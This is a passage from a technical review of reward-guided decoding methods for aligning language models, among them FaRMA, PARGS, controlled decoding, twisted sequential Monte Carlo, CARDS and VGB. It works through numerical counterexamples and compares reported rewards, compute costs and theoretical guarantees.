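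Other judges also mostly preferred alignment-aware decoding. In a study with 40 human raters and 502 judgements, raters chose it over greedy DPO in 58.7% of comparisons and over best-of-2 in 73.5%. The 58.7% result has borderline statistical significance if the judgements were spread evenly over the four baselines. GPT-4 preferred greedy DPO for the smallest model on one dataset, and tests on PPO-trained models gave mixed results.

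The choice of reference model matters. Berdoz and colleagues tried replacing the original 8-billion-parameter model with smaller instruction-tuned Llama models and using contrastive decoding, an earlier method that subtracts a weaker model's log-probabilities. The average reward on one dataset fell from 5.9 to below 2.8, as expected if the ratio's meaning depends on the reference model used in DPO training.

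## Scoring a prefix by its best possible completion

In the modified example, alignment-aware decoding missed a1 because its score for the prefix a reflected how rarely the base policy goes on to write a1. FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment) instead scores a prefix by the reward of the best response that can still follow, however unlikely the base policy is to write it. Rashid and colleagues, whose group also proposed PARGS, motivate FaRMA with one counterexample to PARGS and another to controlled decoding.

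### A counterexample to inherited labels

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. Three of them, g1, g2 and g3, begin with the token g, and the fourth, h1, begins with h. The best response is g1. The dataset contains three comparisons, in which g1 beats h1, h1 beats g2, and h1 beats g3.

Under label inheritance, g beats h once and loses to it twice. By Lemma 2, the trained scores imply that g beats h with probability 1/3, so g scores $\log 2 = 0.693$ below h. If the base policy gives both tokens equal probability and $\beta = 1$, PARGS starts two thirds of responses with h, although only g can lead to the best one. PARGS penalises g because responses that start with g lose more often than they win in the dataset.

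Whether h is the wrong choice depends on the size of the rewards, which the paper's example doesn't specify. Suppose that the base policy follows g with each of its three endings equally often, that the reward of g1 is $d$ higher than that of h1, and that the rewards of g2 and g3 are both $d$ lower than that of h1. A calculation that is not in the paper shows that at $\beta = 1$ the soft value of g exceeds that of h only when $d$ is greater than 0.693. For smaller differences, the KL-regularised optimum also starts with h more often than with g.

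*Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (Rashid, 2026) tests how often a losing prefix can still lead to a good response. Rashid cut the losing summaries in the Reddit test set at 25% or 50% of their length and had the base policy write three new endings for each. A reward model then compared these completions with the winning summary, which beat all three in 62% of cases at the 25% cut and 60% at the 50% cut.

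Rashid takes this as a sign that label inheritance is reasonable on average. If the four texts were equally good, the winner would come first only 25% of the time, so the winners clearly had an advantage. But that advantage may have come from the quality of the winning summaries rather than from the bad beginnings of the others. Completing the winners' beginnings in the same way would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The result also supports FaRMA. In about 40% of cases, at least one of only three completions did as well as the winner or better, so many prefixes labeled "rejected" could still be completed into a good response.

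### A counterexample to average rewards

In the other example, the base policy follows g with a response worth 6 half of the time and one worth −6 otherwise. It always follows h with a response worth 4. Controlled decoding scores g at

$$0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-6) = 0$$

and h at 4. If both tokens are equally likely under the base policy and $\beta = 1$, it starts with g in only 1.8% of responses, and so almost never reaches the best one.

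As in the running example, the average doesn't account for later guidance. At $\beta = 1$, the guided program would almost always choose the ending worth 6 after g, so there is very little risk of the worse endings that lower the average.

### The maximum constraint

FaRMA replaces the average with the maximum. Write $Q$ for the reward of the best response that begins with a given prefix:

$$Q(x, y^{1:i}) = \max_{c}\, r(x, y^{1:i}c).$$

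Finding this number directly would require a search over every continuation. Rashid and colleagues avoid the search with a condition that links each prefix to its one-token extensions:

$$Q(x, y^{1:i}) = \max_{v}\, Q(x, y^{1:i}v).$$

If the condition holds everywhere and $Q$ equals the reward for finished responses, applying the condition token by token until the response ends gives the maximum reward over all continuations. In the running example, a scores 2 and b scores 1. In the counterexample to controlled decoding, g scores 6 and h scores 4.

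This is the central equation of Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. A Q-value is the highest total reward that an agent can still obtain after taking a certain action in a certain state. Here the state is the prompt with the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The general equation adds the immediate reward to a discounted average of the maximum Q-value over the states that might follow. For text, the next state is certain because the program just appends the token, and there is no discount and no reward before the end, so only the maximum remains.

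Replacing the maximum in FaRMA's equation with the base policy's average over next tokens would give the equation behind CD-Q. The soft value approaches the maximum only as $\beta$ goes to infinity, so FaRMA in effect trains scores for an infinite $\beta$ and then decodes with a moderate one.

Training on the constraint requires the scores of all possible next tokens. A conventional reward model would have to run once for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. FaRMA's reward model has the architecture of an ordinary one-directional language model, which reads the prefix and returns a number for every token in one call. The number for token $v$ is the score of the prefix with $v$ appended. Unlike GenARM, which adds up token scores along the response, FaRMA uses only the last token's number as the score of the entire text.

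Scoring all candidates in a single call is less flexible, because the network has to rate them from one internal state, without rereading the text with each candidate in place. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin et al., 2025) made a similar change to Deng and Raffel's reward-augmented decoding. The simpler scorer needed one reward call per token and performed about as well as the original in reducing toxicity and controlling sentiment, so the lost flexibility apparently mattered little in those two tasks.

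### Training and the guarantee

The reward model starts as a copy of the base language model. Training then alternates between two kinds of update:

1. The program draws a batch of preference pairs and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the finished responses.
2. It draws a batch of prefixes from preferred responses, without any preference labels, and moves the score of each prefix towards the highest score among its possible next tokens.

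The loss for the second update is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(Q_\theta(x, y^{1:i}) - \max_{v} Q_\theta(x, y^{1:i}v)\Big)^2,$$

where the maximum serves as the target. No prefix inherits a label from a finished response. The constraint also removes the free offsets that PARGS leaves at each length, because adding 10 to the scores of a and b would break their link to the scores of the finished responses.

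FaRMA samples from the top $k$ candidates, as PARGS does, but needs only one reward call per token regardless of $k$.

Rashid and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, every prefix of the best response scores at least as high as any other prefix for the same prompt. Under these conditions, a prefix's score is the reward of its best possible completion. Every prefix of the best response can be completed to earn the highest possible reward, so no other prefix can score higher.

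Always choosing the highest-scoring token would therefore produce a best response. FaRMA does not guarantee this, because it also uses the base policy and samples at random. In the counterexample to controlled decoding, 88.1% of FaRMA's responses start with g at $\beta = 1$.

The theorem also assumes that training has converged, but the actual training was brief. It used five rounds with batches of 8,000 examples for summarisation, seven with 6,000 for dialogue, and three with 8,000 for UltraFeedback. Each constraint update compares a prefix only with texts one token longer, so if the scores were separate entries in a table, information about the final reward would move back one token per update. Reaching a prefix 50 tokens from the end would take 50 updates in the right order. The neural network can reduce this number by generalising between similar texts, but the theorem doesn't cover how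 well it does so.

### Dependence on the base policy

Rashid and colleagues argued in their February 2025 preprint that it makes no sense to improve a base policy with a value function that depends on that policy. In the published version, they say only that the dependence can introduce a bias. In both, they argue that a prefix's value should depend only on preferences between full responses.

Scoring a prefix by its best possible completion is hard to reconcile with the aim of RLHF, because the KL-regularised optimum depends on the base policy. A prefix is worth less if its best completion requires a large departure from that policy.

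The paper's own example shows the effect. The following calculations are not in the paper. They give the probability of starting with the risky prefix g, which leads to 6 or −6, when the alternative leads surely to 4:

| Method | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 0.449 | 0.787 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.310 | 0.018 |
| FaRMA | 0.599 | 0.881 |

The soft value ranks g above h only when $\beta$ is above about 0.34. With weaker guidance, h is the better choice because the program would still write the response worth −6 too often. Whatever the value of $\beta$, controlled decoding chooses h and FaRMA chooses g. Of these two methods, controlled decoding makes the larger error at $\beta = 1$.

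Now suppose the base policy writes the good ending after g in only 1% of cases. At $\beta = 1$, the soft value of g drops from 5.31 to 1.40, and the exact probability of starting with g drops to 0.069, but FaRMA still starts with g with probability 0.881. FaRMA's average reward is higher than the optimal policy's (5.76 against 4.14) because it nearly always writes the good ending after g. But its divergence from the base policy is also higher (4.38 against 0.76), so its net value is lower (1.38 against 3.38).

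The filter for the top $k$ candidates could make the results much worse, because a FaRMA score can reflect a reward that the decoding program cannot reach. If the filter excludes the rare ending, the program starts with g in 88.1% of cases and can then write only the response worth −6, so the average reward is −4.8.

In general, the soft value obeys

$$Q(x,u) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(c^* \mid x, u) \;\le\; V(x,u) \;\le\; Q(x,u),$$

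where $c^*$ is the best continuation of the prefix $u$. The upper limit holds because an average cannot exceed the largest value, and the lower one keeps only the best continuation in the sum that defines $V$. So the maximum can overvalue a prefix by as much as the improbability of its best ending allows. When two candidates have similarly probable good endings, most of this error cancels.

The running example is such a case, since the best endings of a and b both have probability 1/2. With FaRMA's scores of 2 and 1, the probability of a is 0.731, compared with the exact 0.669. The average reward is higher than the optimum's (1.606 against 1.532), and the net value is negligibly lower (1.024 against 1.033). In the modified example, where the base policy follows a with 1 only a tenth of the time, the exact probability of a falls to 0.316, but FaRMA's remains 0.731.

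Another difficulty is that the writer of a long response can recover from nearly any opening, for instance by starting again in the next sentence. If the best possible completion is almost equally good after every candidate token, the maximum hardly distinguishes between them, and guidance becomes weak where the base policy's usual continuations would have been informative. A trained network may avoid this because it learns from a limited set of texts and never finds the true maximum, but then its success would not come from the property the theorem proves.

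A perfect FaRMA score would have the practical advantage of remaining correct for any base model, because it doesn't depend on the base policy. Rashid points out that controlled decoding, by contrast, needs new samples and new training for each base model. Mudgal and colleagues did reuse their CD-Q scorers on other models without retraining, but only to choose between blocks of text.

### Inflated scores for rare tokens

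The maximum over a large vocabulary is also sensitive to errors. Suppose 50,000 candidate tokens all have the same true score, and the network's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate is then about 0.42 too high on average. The constraint copies this value into the score of the preceding prefix, and the prefixes it competes with have errors too. If this happened at each of 20 positions, the errors would add up to more than 8 points.

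Q-learning is known for this kind of overestimation, but in many settings it partly corrects itself, because an agent that overrates an action will try it and get a worse result than predicted. FaRMA learns from a fixed set of texts, so it never tries the tokens it scores highest. The constraint loss raises the prefix's score to match an overrated token's but doesn't change the token's own score, and the Bradley-Terry loss applies only to finished responses in the data. A token that never appears in that position in the data can therefore keep its high score, unless training on other texts happens to lower it.

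Inflation shared by all candidates would be harmless, since renormalisation removes it. The experiments also show no sign of a severe problem. In summarisation, FaRMA's average reward rose from 1.33 at $\beta = 0.5$ to 1.77 at 1.0 and 2.11 at 1.5, and was 2.10 at 2.0, the largest value tested. Taking the maximum only over tokens that are plausible under the base policy would reduce the risk, but the score would then depend on the base policy again.

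### Rewards, calls and times

Rashid and colleagues compared FaRMA with earlier methods on 100 Reddit posts and 50 dialogue prompts from HH-RLHF. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote the summaries and Pythia-2.8B the dialogue responses. The reward models in the table were as large as the base models, and a separate full-response reward model scored the output. Standard errors are in brackets, the times are for the whole test set, and the calls are reward-model calls per response:

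| Method | Summary reward | Minutes | Calls | Dialogue reward | Minutes | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, no guidance | 0.98 (0.18) | 2 | – | 1.18 (0.12) | 2 | – |
| ARGS | 1.46 (0.16) | 32 | 597 | 1.41 (0.18) | 26 | 719 |
| PARGS | 1.56 (0.19) | 31 | 584 | 1.63 (0.17) | 31 | 769 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 (0.16) | 29 | 603 | 1.24 (0.13) | 27 | 635 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 (0.15) | 5 | 53 | 1.80 (0.18) | 5 | 90 |
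| CARDS | 1.73 (0.16) | 17 | 33 | 1.92 (0.19) | 20 | 42 |
| DPO | 2.08 (0.18) | 2 | – | 1.73 (0.17) | 2 | – |
| PPO | 2.05 (0.14) | 2 | – | 1.92 (0.22) | 2 | – |

The gain in speed is the most convincing result. For summaries, FaRMA made about 107 model calls per response, including calls to the base policy, while PARGS made 642. Their running times also differed by a factor of six. CARDS, which chooses among short segments, called its reward model less often than FaRMA did, but it called the base policy 305 times per summary.

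The evidence on quality is weaker. FaRMA's lead over PARGS in summarisation is about twice its standard error, if the two samples are independent. In dialogue the lead is less than one standard error, and CARDS scored higher than FaRMA. FaRMA's dialogue responses were also longer, averaging 90 tokens, against 77 for PARGS and 63 for controlled decoding. If the evaluating reward model gave longer answers higher scores, length would account for some of the difference.

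CARDS could have scored even higher with a different reward threshold. Rashid and colleagues set the threshold to DPO's average reward. With a threshold of 8.5, CARDS reached 2.60 in summarisation but took 78 minutes, and with 4.25 it reached 2.81 in dialogue in 50 minutes. FaRMA was a better choice than CARDS unless a high reward mattered more than a short running time.

Smaller reward models saved more time in dialogue. One with a billion parameters scored 1.56 in 3 minutes, and one with 400 million scored 1.49 in 2 minutes, which is the same time as unguided sampling when rounded to the nearest minute. In the preprint, a model half the size of the base model had scored only 1.41, so score differences of this size are weak evidence of how parameter count affects performance.

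On UltraFeedback, with Zephyr-7B as the base model and 50 prompts, PARGS had the highest average reward:

| Method | Reward | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, no guidance | −1.62 (0.28) | 5 |
| ARGS | −1.35 (0.31) | 48 |
| PARGS | −1.01 (0.26) | 50 |
| FaRMA | −1.20 (0.21) | 11 |
| DPO | −1.22 (0.29) | 5 |

The paper's text still says that FaRMA has the best reward, which was true in the preprint's table, before PARGS was added. The difference between PARGS and FaRMA is well within the margin of error, so FaRMA's advantage here is again that it took less than a quarter of the time.

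Training FaRMA took less time and memory than fine-tuning with DPO or PPO. On a single A100 GPU with the Llama model, training took 82 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for FaRMA, 254 minutes and 28 gigabytes for DPO, and 238 minutes and 30 gigabytes for PPO. But the trained DPO and PPO models generate text as fast as the base model, so with enough use, the time they save per response compared with FaRMA outweighs their longer training.

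FaRMA's responses also remained varied. The average ROUGE-L overlap between ten dialogue responses to the same prompt was 0.24 for FaRMA, 0.29 for the unguided model, 0.33 for PARGS and 0.86 for CARDS. In summarisation, it was 0.21 for FaRMA and 0.20 for the unguided model.

High rewards did not always mean accurate text. One published example summarises a post by a woman who is tired of always having to suggest plans with her boyfriend. In FaRMA's summary, he is more likely to suggest them, and the samples from ARGS, controlled decoding, CARDS and DPO contain similar mistakes. FaRMA's response to a request for a guide to being morally good recommended a book attributed to John Rawls that he does not seem to have written. The CARDS response to the same request turned into a passage about an HIV protein. These are single samples from small models, but they show errors that an average reward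 can hide.

### The smaller lead of PARGS over ARGS

PARGS leads ARGS on summarisation by 0.10 points here, which is less than half the lead's standard error. In PARGS's own paper, the lead was 0.79 points (2.36 to 1.57).

Several parts of the set-up changed between the two experiments. The earlier one guided GPT2-large with DeBERTa-v3-large, which reads text in both directions. The later one used the newer Llama model both to generate text and to guide generation, and a different reward model graded the output. Unguided summaries scored −0.11 in the first experiment and 0.98 in the second, though the two graders' scales may differ.

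All guidance helped less in the later experiment. The gain over unguided sampling fell from 1.68 points to 0.48 for ARGS and from 2.47 to 0.58 for PARGS. A stronger base model may have left less room for improvement. Another possible reason is that a one-directional reward model scores unfinished text more sensibly even when trained only on finished responses, which would reduce the benefit of training on prefixes. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

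The lead did not shrink in dialogue, where it was 0.09 points with Llama-2-7b and 0.22 with Pythia-2.8B, but neither lead is distinguishable from zero.

PARGS also did not outscore ARGS on grammatical error correction, where FaRMA scored highest. For this task, *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* reports p-values of 0.030 for FaRMA against the unguided model, 0.038 against ARGS and 0.054 against PARGS. Only the comparison with PARGS misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but the three values are too close for this difference to mean much. None would be significant after a standard correction for running three tests.

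## Correcting the errors of token-by-token guidance

ARGS, PARGS, GenARM and FaRMA add one token at a time and cannot remove any. If every continuation of a prefix is bad, the decoding program still renormalises the candidates' weights and picks one. Renormalising discards the evidence that the prefix was a mistake, because two candidates with scores of −5 and −6 have the same relative odds as two with scores of 5 and 4.

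In the running example, PARGS starts 55.5% of responses with b. The second normaliser is 1.859 after b and 3.762 after a, a sign that b was a poor start, but PARGS computes it only after writing the first token.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, point out that a method that keeps only one unfinished response can recover from an early misconception only by correcting it later in the same text, because it has no alternative to switch to. A one-sentence summary, unlike a long chain of reasoning, has no room for such a correction.

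### How small errors add up

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows with a simple example how small errors in the prefix scores grow with length. The base policy writes "red", "green" or "blue" with equal probability at every position, and a response is acceptable if it never contains "blue". The optimum therefore chooses between "red" and "green" with equal probability. If the exponentiated score, $e^{\beta s}$, is 10% too high for every prefix that ends in "red", the program instead writes "red" with probability 1.1/2.1 = 0.524 at every position.

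A single such choice is almost harmless, but as the choices accumulate, the distribution over full responses drifts away from the optimum. The drift can be measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of responses. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in this example the distance grows at least in proportion to the square root of the response length until it approaches its maximum of 1. By a normal approximation, it is 0.19 for 100 tokens, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. Every response is still acceptable, so its reward would not reveal the problem.

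Scores that arrive late cause a different failure. Suppose that the reward is the number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, the base policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy writes 1 with probability 0.731 at each position. If the score of each prefix ignores its last token, the two candidates always get the same score, and guidance leaves the probability at 0.5. The next score does reflect that token, but by then it has already been chosen. Something similar could happen with a reward model that lowers its score for a bad sentence only at the full stop.

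Errors do not build up in this way if the scores are the exact soft values of some other reward. The program then samples from the optimal policy for that reward, so the only error comes from the reward itself. The running totals of DPO's log-ratios have this property, as shown earlier, but a separately trained prefix scorer generally does not. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why implicitly learned values have seemed more effective for token-by-token guidance.

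### Weighting several partial responses

Sequential Monte Carlo is a long-established statistical method that keeps several partial samples and copies the promising ones. Zhao and colleagues apply it to language models, using learned scores for prefixes. They call the exponentiated score a twist, hence the name twisted sequential Monte Carlo.

Write $\psi(y^{1:i}) = e^{\beta s(x,\,y^{1:i})}$ for the twist of a prefix, and suppose that finished responses have the correct twist, $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. The normaliser at step $i$ is

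$$Z_i(y^{1:i-1}) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y^{1:i-1})\,\psi(y^{1:i-1}v).$$

The token-level policy writes some responses too often and others too rarely. An importance weight corrects for this by dividing the probability a response should have by the probability with which the sampler produces it. Leaving out the constant $Z(x)$, the weight is

$$W(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\psi(y^{1:i})/Z_i(y^{1:i-1})} = Z_1\prod_{i=2}^{n}\frac{Z_i(y^{1:i-1})}{\psi(y^{1:i-1})}.$$

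The base policy's probabilities cancel, and so does the reward, because it equals the last score. Each remaining factor is the average twist of a prefix's one-token extensions divided by the prefix's own twist. A factor above 1 means the prefix scored too low, given what can follow it. If the soft values are exact, every factor after $Z_1$ equals 1, so all responses have the same weight and need no correction.

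For responses that start with a in the running example, the factor is 3.762/0.801 = 4.70, because PARGS scores a at −0.222. For those that start with b, whose score is 0, it is 1.859. Only the ratio matters, and multiplying both numbers by 0.801 gives weights of 3.762 and 1.488. The corrected probability of starting with a is

$$\frac{0.445 \times 3.762}{0.445 \times 3.762 + 0.555 \times 1.488} = 0.669,$$

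as at the optimum. The weights use the normalisers that PARGS computes anyway and then discards.

The full procedure applies the factors while it is still writing. It keeps $K$ partial responses and repeats three steps at each position:

1. It extends every partial response by one token drawn from the token-level policy.
2. It computes the new factor in each one's weight.
3. It draws $K$ partial responses from the current ones in proportion to these weights, with replacement, so it copies strong ones and drops weak ones.

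At the end, it samples one finished response with probability proportional to its final weight. If the prefix scorer only approximates the reward of finished responses, the final weight also includes the correction $e^{\beta r}/\psi$, so the selection uses the real reward model's score. The free offsets that PARGS leaves at each length don't change the relative weights, because they multiply the weights of all partial responses of that length by the same number.

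### Why a few samples are not enough

The weights are exact, but the program can apply them only to the responses it happens to have drawn. The following figures, which are not from the paper, give the probability that the chosen response in the running example starts with a:

| Responses kept | Probability of starting with a |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.445 |
| 2 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.613 |
| 8 | 0.643 |
| No limit | 0.669 |

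With two responses, both start with b in 31% of runs, and no weighting can then select a response that starts with a. Even eight responses leave about an eighth of the original error. The amount of computation also grows with $K$, because the program must extend and score all $K$ responses.

If the program waits until the end to apply the weights, the problem gets much worse as responses get longer. In the "red" and "green" example, the weights of 1,000-token responses vary so much that about ten samples are only as informative as one sample from the optimum. At 3,000 tokens, it takes about 900. Resampling at every position limits this variation, because in this example no two weights differ by more than 10% at any step. However, the surviving responses increasingly share the same beginning, and a prefix that is dropped because it scored badly too early can't be recovered.

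Beam search keeps the highest-scoring prefixes instead of drawing them at random. Rohatgi and colleagues show that it can fail even when each prefix's score is the exact average reward of its completions. Take random strings of 20 bits. A string that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. A string that starts with 1 always has a reward of about 0.002. The average reward is twice as high after a first bit of 1 as after a 0, so always taking the higher-scoring bit leads to a reward of about 0.002, and beam search does the same unless it keeps hundreds of prefixes. Sampling strings in proportion to their reward gives the full reward of 1 a third of the time.

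*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) uses importance weights without any prefix scores. The method adds random noise to the internal vectors from which the language model computes its next-token probabilities, generates a batch of full responses and weights each one by its exponentiated reward. It then shifts the average noise for the next batch towards the noise that produced the heavily weighted responses. It repeats this process because plain importance sampling needs too many samples when the first guess is far from the target. Rewards rose faster than with best-of-N for the same number of generated responses. The method returns the best response it has generated, so it searches for a high reward instead of sampling from the optimum.

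### Learning the twists

Zhao and colleagues train their twists with contrastive twist learning, which raises the scores of prefixes cut from responses drawn from the optimum and lowers the scores of prefixes that are likely under the current twists. For the first token of the running example, the probability of a is 0.669 under the optimum and 0.445 under the PARGS scores. The update therefore raises the score of a and lowers that of b, each in proportion to the difference of 0.224, and it stops when the two probabilities are equal.

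This requires samples from the optimum, which the method itself is supposed to produce. When exact samples take too much compute, Zhao and colleagues draw full responses with the current twists and weight them by the true reward. If a batch contains no good response, the weighting provides no useful training signal, so early training depends partly on luck.

They also tested other ways to learn the scores. Soft Q-learning fits the equation that links a prefix's soft value to those of its extensions. SIXO trains a classifier to distinguish prefixes of responses from the optimum from prefixes that the base policy wrote. PPO and distributional policy gradient, or DPG, fine-tune the language model instead. The table gives the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the optimum, without resampling, so lower is better:

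| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.9 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 0.94 | 31.4 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 0.73 | 20.3 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 1.01 | 60.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.04 | 19.4 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 0.72 | 13.3 |

FUDGE did worst among the learned scores on all three tasks, although with unlimited data it would learn the same scores as the others. Its yes-or-no labels probably made learning noisier. Contrastive scores came about as close to the optimum as fine-tuning did on the first task and closer on the second, but fell well behind on infilling, which means writing 15 tokens that lead up to a given ending of 10 tokens. These tests were very small, with stories from a model with 33 million parameters and reviews from GPT2-Medium, each using a single prompt.

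In a harder version of the first task, a story counted only if a classifier gave it more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Finding one by sampling from the base policy could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Weighting finished stories from the base policy generally failed because none of the samples qualified. Resampling with learned twists eventually worked, and using the twists to choose the tokens as well cut the number of samples needed by orders of magnitude. Once the twists guided the tokens, resampling made no visible difference. So the correction matters most when the scores are poor, which is also when it needs the most samples.

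### Redrawing weak segments

CARDS, which appeared in earlier comparisons, works on short passages instead of single tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, start from the observation that a language model is usually confident in the middle of a phrase and less so at the start of the next one. They measure this uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution,

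$$H = -\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y^{1:i-1})\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y^{1:i-1}),$$

which is zero when one token is certain and large when many are plausible. When the entropy reaches a set threshold, the current segment ends. A cap, for instance of 32 tokens, stops segments from running on.

An ordinary full-response reward model then scores the text including the new segment. The program accepts the segment with probability

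$$\min\big(1,\; e^{\beta(r - \tau)}\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\tau$ is a reward threshold. If it rejects the segment, it draws another from the same starting point. With $\beta = 2$, a segment that scores 0.5 below the threshold has a 37% chance of acceptance, while any segment at or above the threshold always passes.

The threshold rises linearly as the response grows, because longer prefixes tend to score higher. It starts slightly above the reward model's score for the prompt alone and ends at a target reward that the user sets. Li and colleagues start it high because they expect early segments to matter most for the quality of the whole response.

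They argue that where a text is cut affects the accuracy of its score more than how the score is computed. On HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, an ordinary reward model was almost as accurate on text cut at uncertain points as on full responses. It did better than two other ways of scoring partial text, self-evaluation by the language model and weighted rewards based on a DPO model's probabilities. Scores at these points also correlated strongly with final rewards. This fits the earlier suspicion that reward models score prefixes inaccurately when they end mid-phrase. But the accuracy test compared separate responses, whereas CARDS has to judge alternatives that share a beginning, which is harder.

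Li and colleagues report that CARDS takes about 70% less decoding time than earlier guided-decoding methods, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 rated its responses as better or equally good in over 90% of comparisons. CARDS calls the reward model less often than ARGS and discards less text than best-of-N. Rejected segments can still add many calls to the base policy, as in the FaRMA comparison, where CARDS made 305 per summary.

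CARDS samples only approximately, for two reasons. First, exact rejection sampling needs a threshold at least as high as the best possible score, but CARDS uses a lower one to save time, so it treats good and excellent segments alike. Second, even with exact rejection, each segment would follow the base policy's probabilities times the exponentiated prefix score, renormalised after every prefix. This is the token-level policy with segments in place of tokens, so it has the same bias, although a 200-token response might involve 20 decisions instead of 200.

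CARDS also never revisits an accepted segment. After a bad prefix, most new segments fall below the threshold, so the program keeps redrawing them instead of revising the prefix. Another problem is that reward levels are arbitrary for each prompt, so the same target reward may be easy to reach on one prompt and nearly impossible on another.

### Going back

Rohatgi and colleagues let the program delete tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, treats generation as a random walk on the tree of all possible prefixes. From a prefix $u$, the walk can append any token $v$ or remove the last token of $u$. The relative probabilities are:

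- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, u)\,\psi(uv)$ for appending $v$, exactly as in the token-level policy;
- $\psi(u)$ for removing the last token.

The walk also stays at its current prefix half the time, because otherwise it would always alternate between prefixes of even and odd length.

The link between a prefix $u$ and its extension $uv$ can be given the strength $\pi_{\text{ref}}(uv \mid x)\,\psi(uv)$. Each move of the walk then follows a link from the current text with probability proportional to the link's strength. In the long run, such a walk visits each text in proportion to the total strength of its links. A finished response has only one link, which leads back to the text without its last token and has strength $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. Among finished responses, the visits therefore follow the KL-regularised optimum, no matter how wrong the scores of unfinished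 responses are.

With the PARGS scores in the running example, the walk (ignoring pauses) returns to the start from b in 35.0% of cases and from a in 17.5%. In the long run, it spends 38% of its time at finished responses, and 66.9% of those start with a.

The time this takes still depends on the scores. Rohatgi and colleagues assume that the rewards of finished responses are exact and that the twist of every prefix is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the correct value. For a response of $n$ tokens, they prove that about $n^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, bring the distribution over finished responses arbitrarily close to the optimum. The walk may stop at an unfinished text and have to be run again, so the total can reach about $n^3$ steps. A known modification reduces this to about $n^2$. For 200 tokens, $n^2$ is 40,000, whereas ordinary decoding takes 200 steps.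 Without exact final rewards, the walk cannot converge to the optimum, but the errors still do not grow with length.

The free offsets in the PARGS scores now affect how quickly the walk moves between lengths. Adding 10 to every score at one length leaves the final distribution unchanged, but the walk spends more time near that length and takes far longer to reach the others.

No one can check that every prefix score is within a fixed factor of its correct value, and training does not ensure it. A second theorem requires only that the ratio between the learned and correct twists, averaged over prefixes from the optimum, is at most $1+\varepsilon$ in both directions, but its guarantee is much weaker. VGB produces each response with a probability at most $48n(1+\varepsilon)^2/\delta$ times too small, except for a fraction $\delta$ of what the optimum would write. With $n = 200$ tokens, $\varepsilon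 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that factor is 384,000.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that several more natural assumptions, including a small mean squared error in the soft values, are not enough for any efficient algorithm to succeed. Prefix scorers usually learn by minimising a squared error, so a low training loss does not by itself guarantee that even a sophisticated sampler can use the scores.

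The experiments used tasks with a yes-or-no reward. In the "red" and "green" task with learned scores, VGB stayed closer to the optimum than the token-level policy, and its advantage grew with length. In another task, a small language model completed strings of brackets after an unusual beginning. With the same number of calls to the language model, no setting of block-wise best-of-N or block-wise rejection sampling beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity.

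In the most realistic test, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. Over 20 runs, the error in the distribution of their lengths was 69.8 for VGB (standard error 8.0) and 92.2 for the token-level policy (6.6), a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the test cases and on the share of distinct ones. In the last task, the same model had to write sentences without the letter "e". VGB needed no trained scorer, only a rough guess at how often the model would use an "e". GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those of the usual method, which blocks each forbidden token as it comes up.

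In practice, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first finished response, which saves time but loses the guarantee. In the running example, this shortcut raises the probability of starting with "a" only from 0.445 to 0.504. Most of the gains also came with extra computation, and none of the tests used a reward model trained on human preferences.

### Searching harder in selected places

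If early mistakes are the hardest to undo, a program could use more of its computation to avoid them. The block-wise search that Quamar and colleagues published in October 2025 draws more candidates for the first blocks. A schedule of 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates, for example, takes as much computation as drawing 3 for each of four blocks. Drawing more candidates early worked better than an even split, which worked better than drawing most of them at the end. This ranking held for harmlessness, positive film reviews and school mathematics.

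The front-loaded search beat best-of-30 at equal compute in 31 of the 32 combinations of eight models and four datasets. Averaged across the models, its win rate was higher by 6.5 percentage points on HH-RLHF, 8.4 on a second set of harmful questions, 5.2 on film reviews and 9.3 on mathematics. Each win rate comes from about 300 prompts, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but the consistency is convincing. However, the mathematics figures are hard to interpret as win rates against the unguided model. Pythia-6.9B scored 19.1% with the front-loaded search and 21.7% with best-of-30, which would mean that both methods made its answers worse, unless ties counted as losses.

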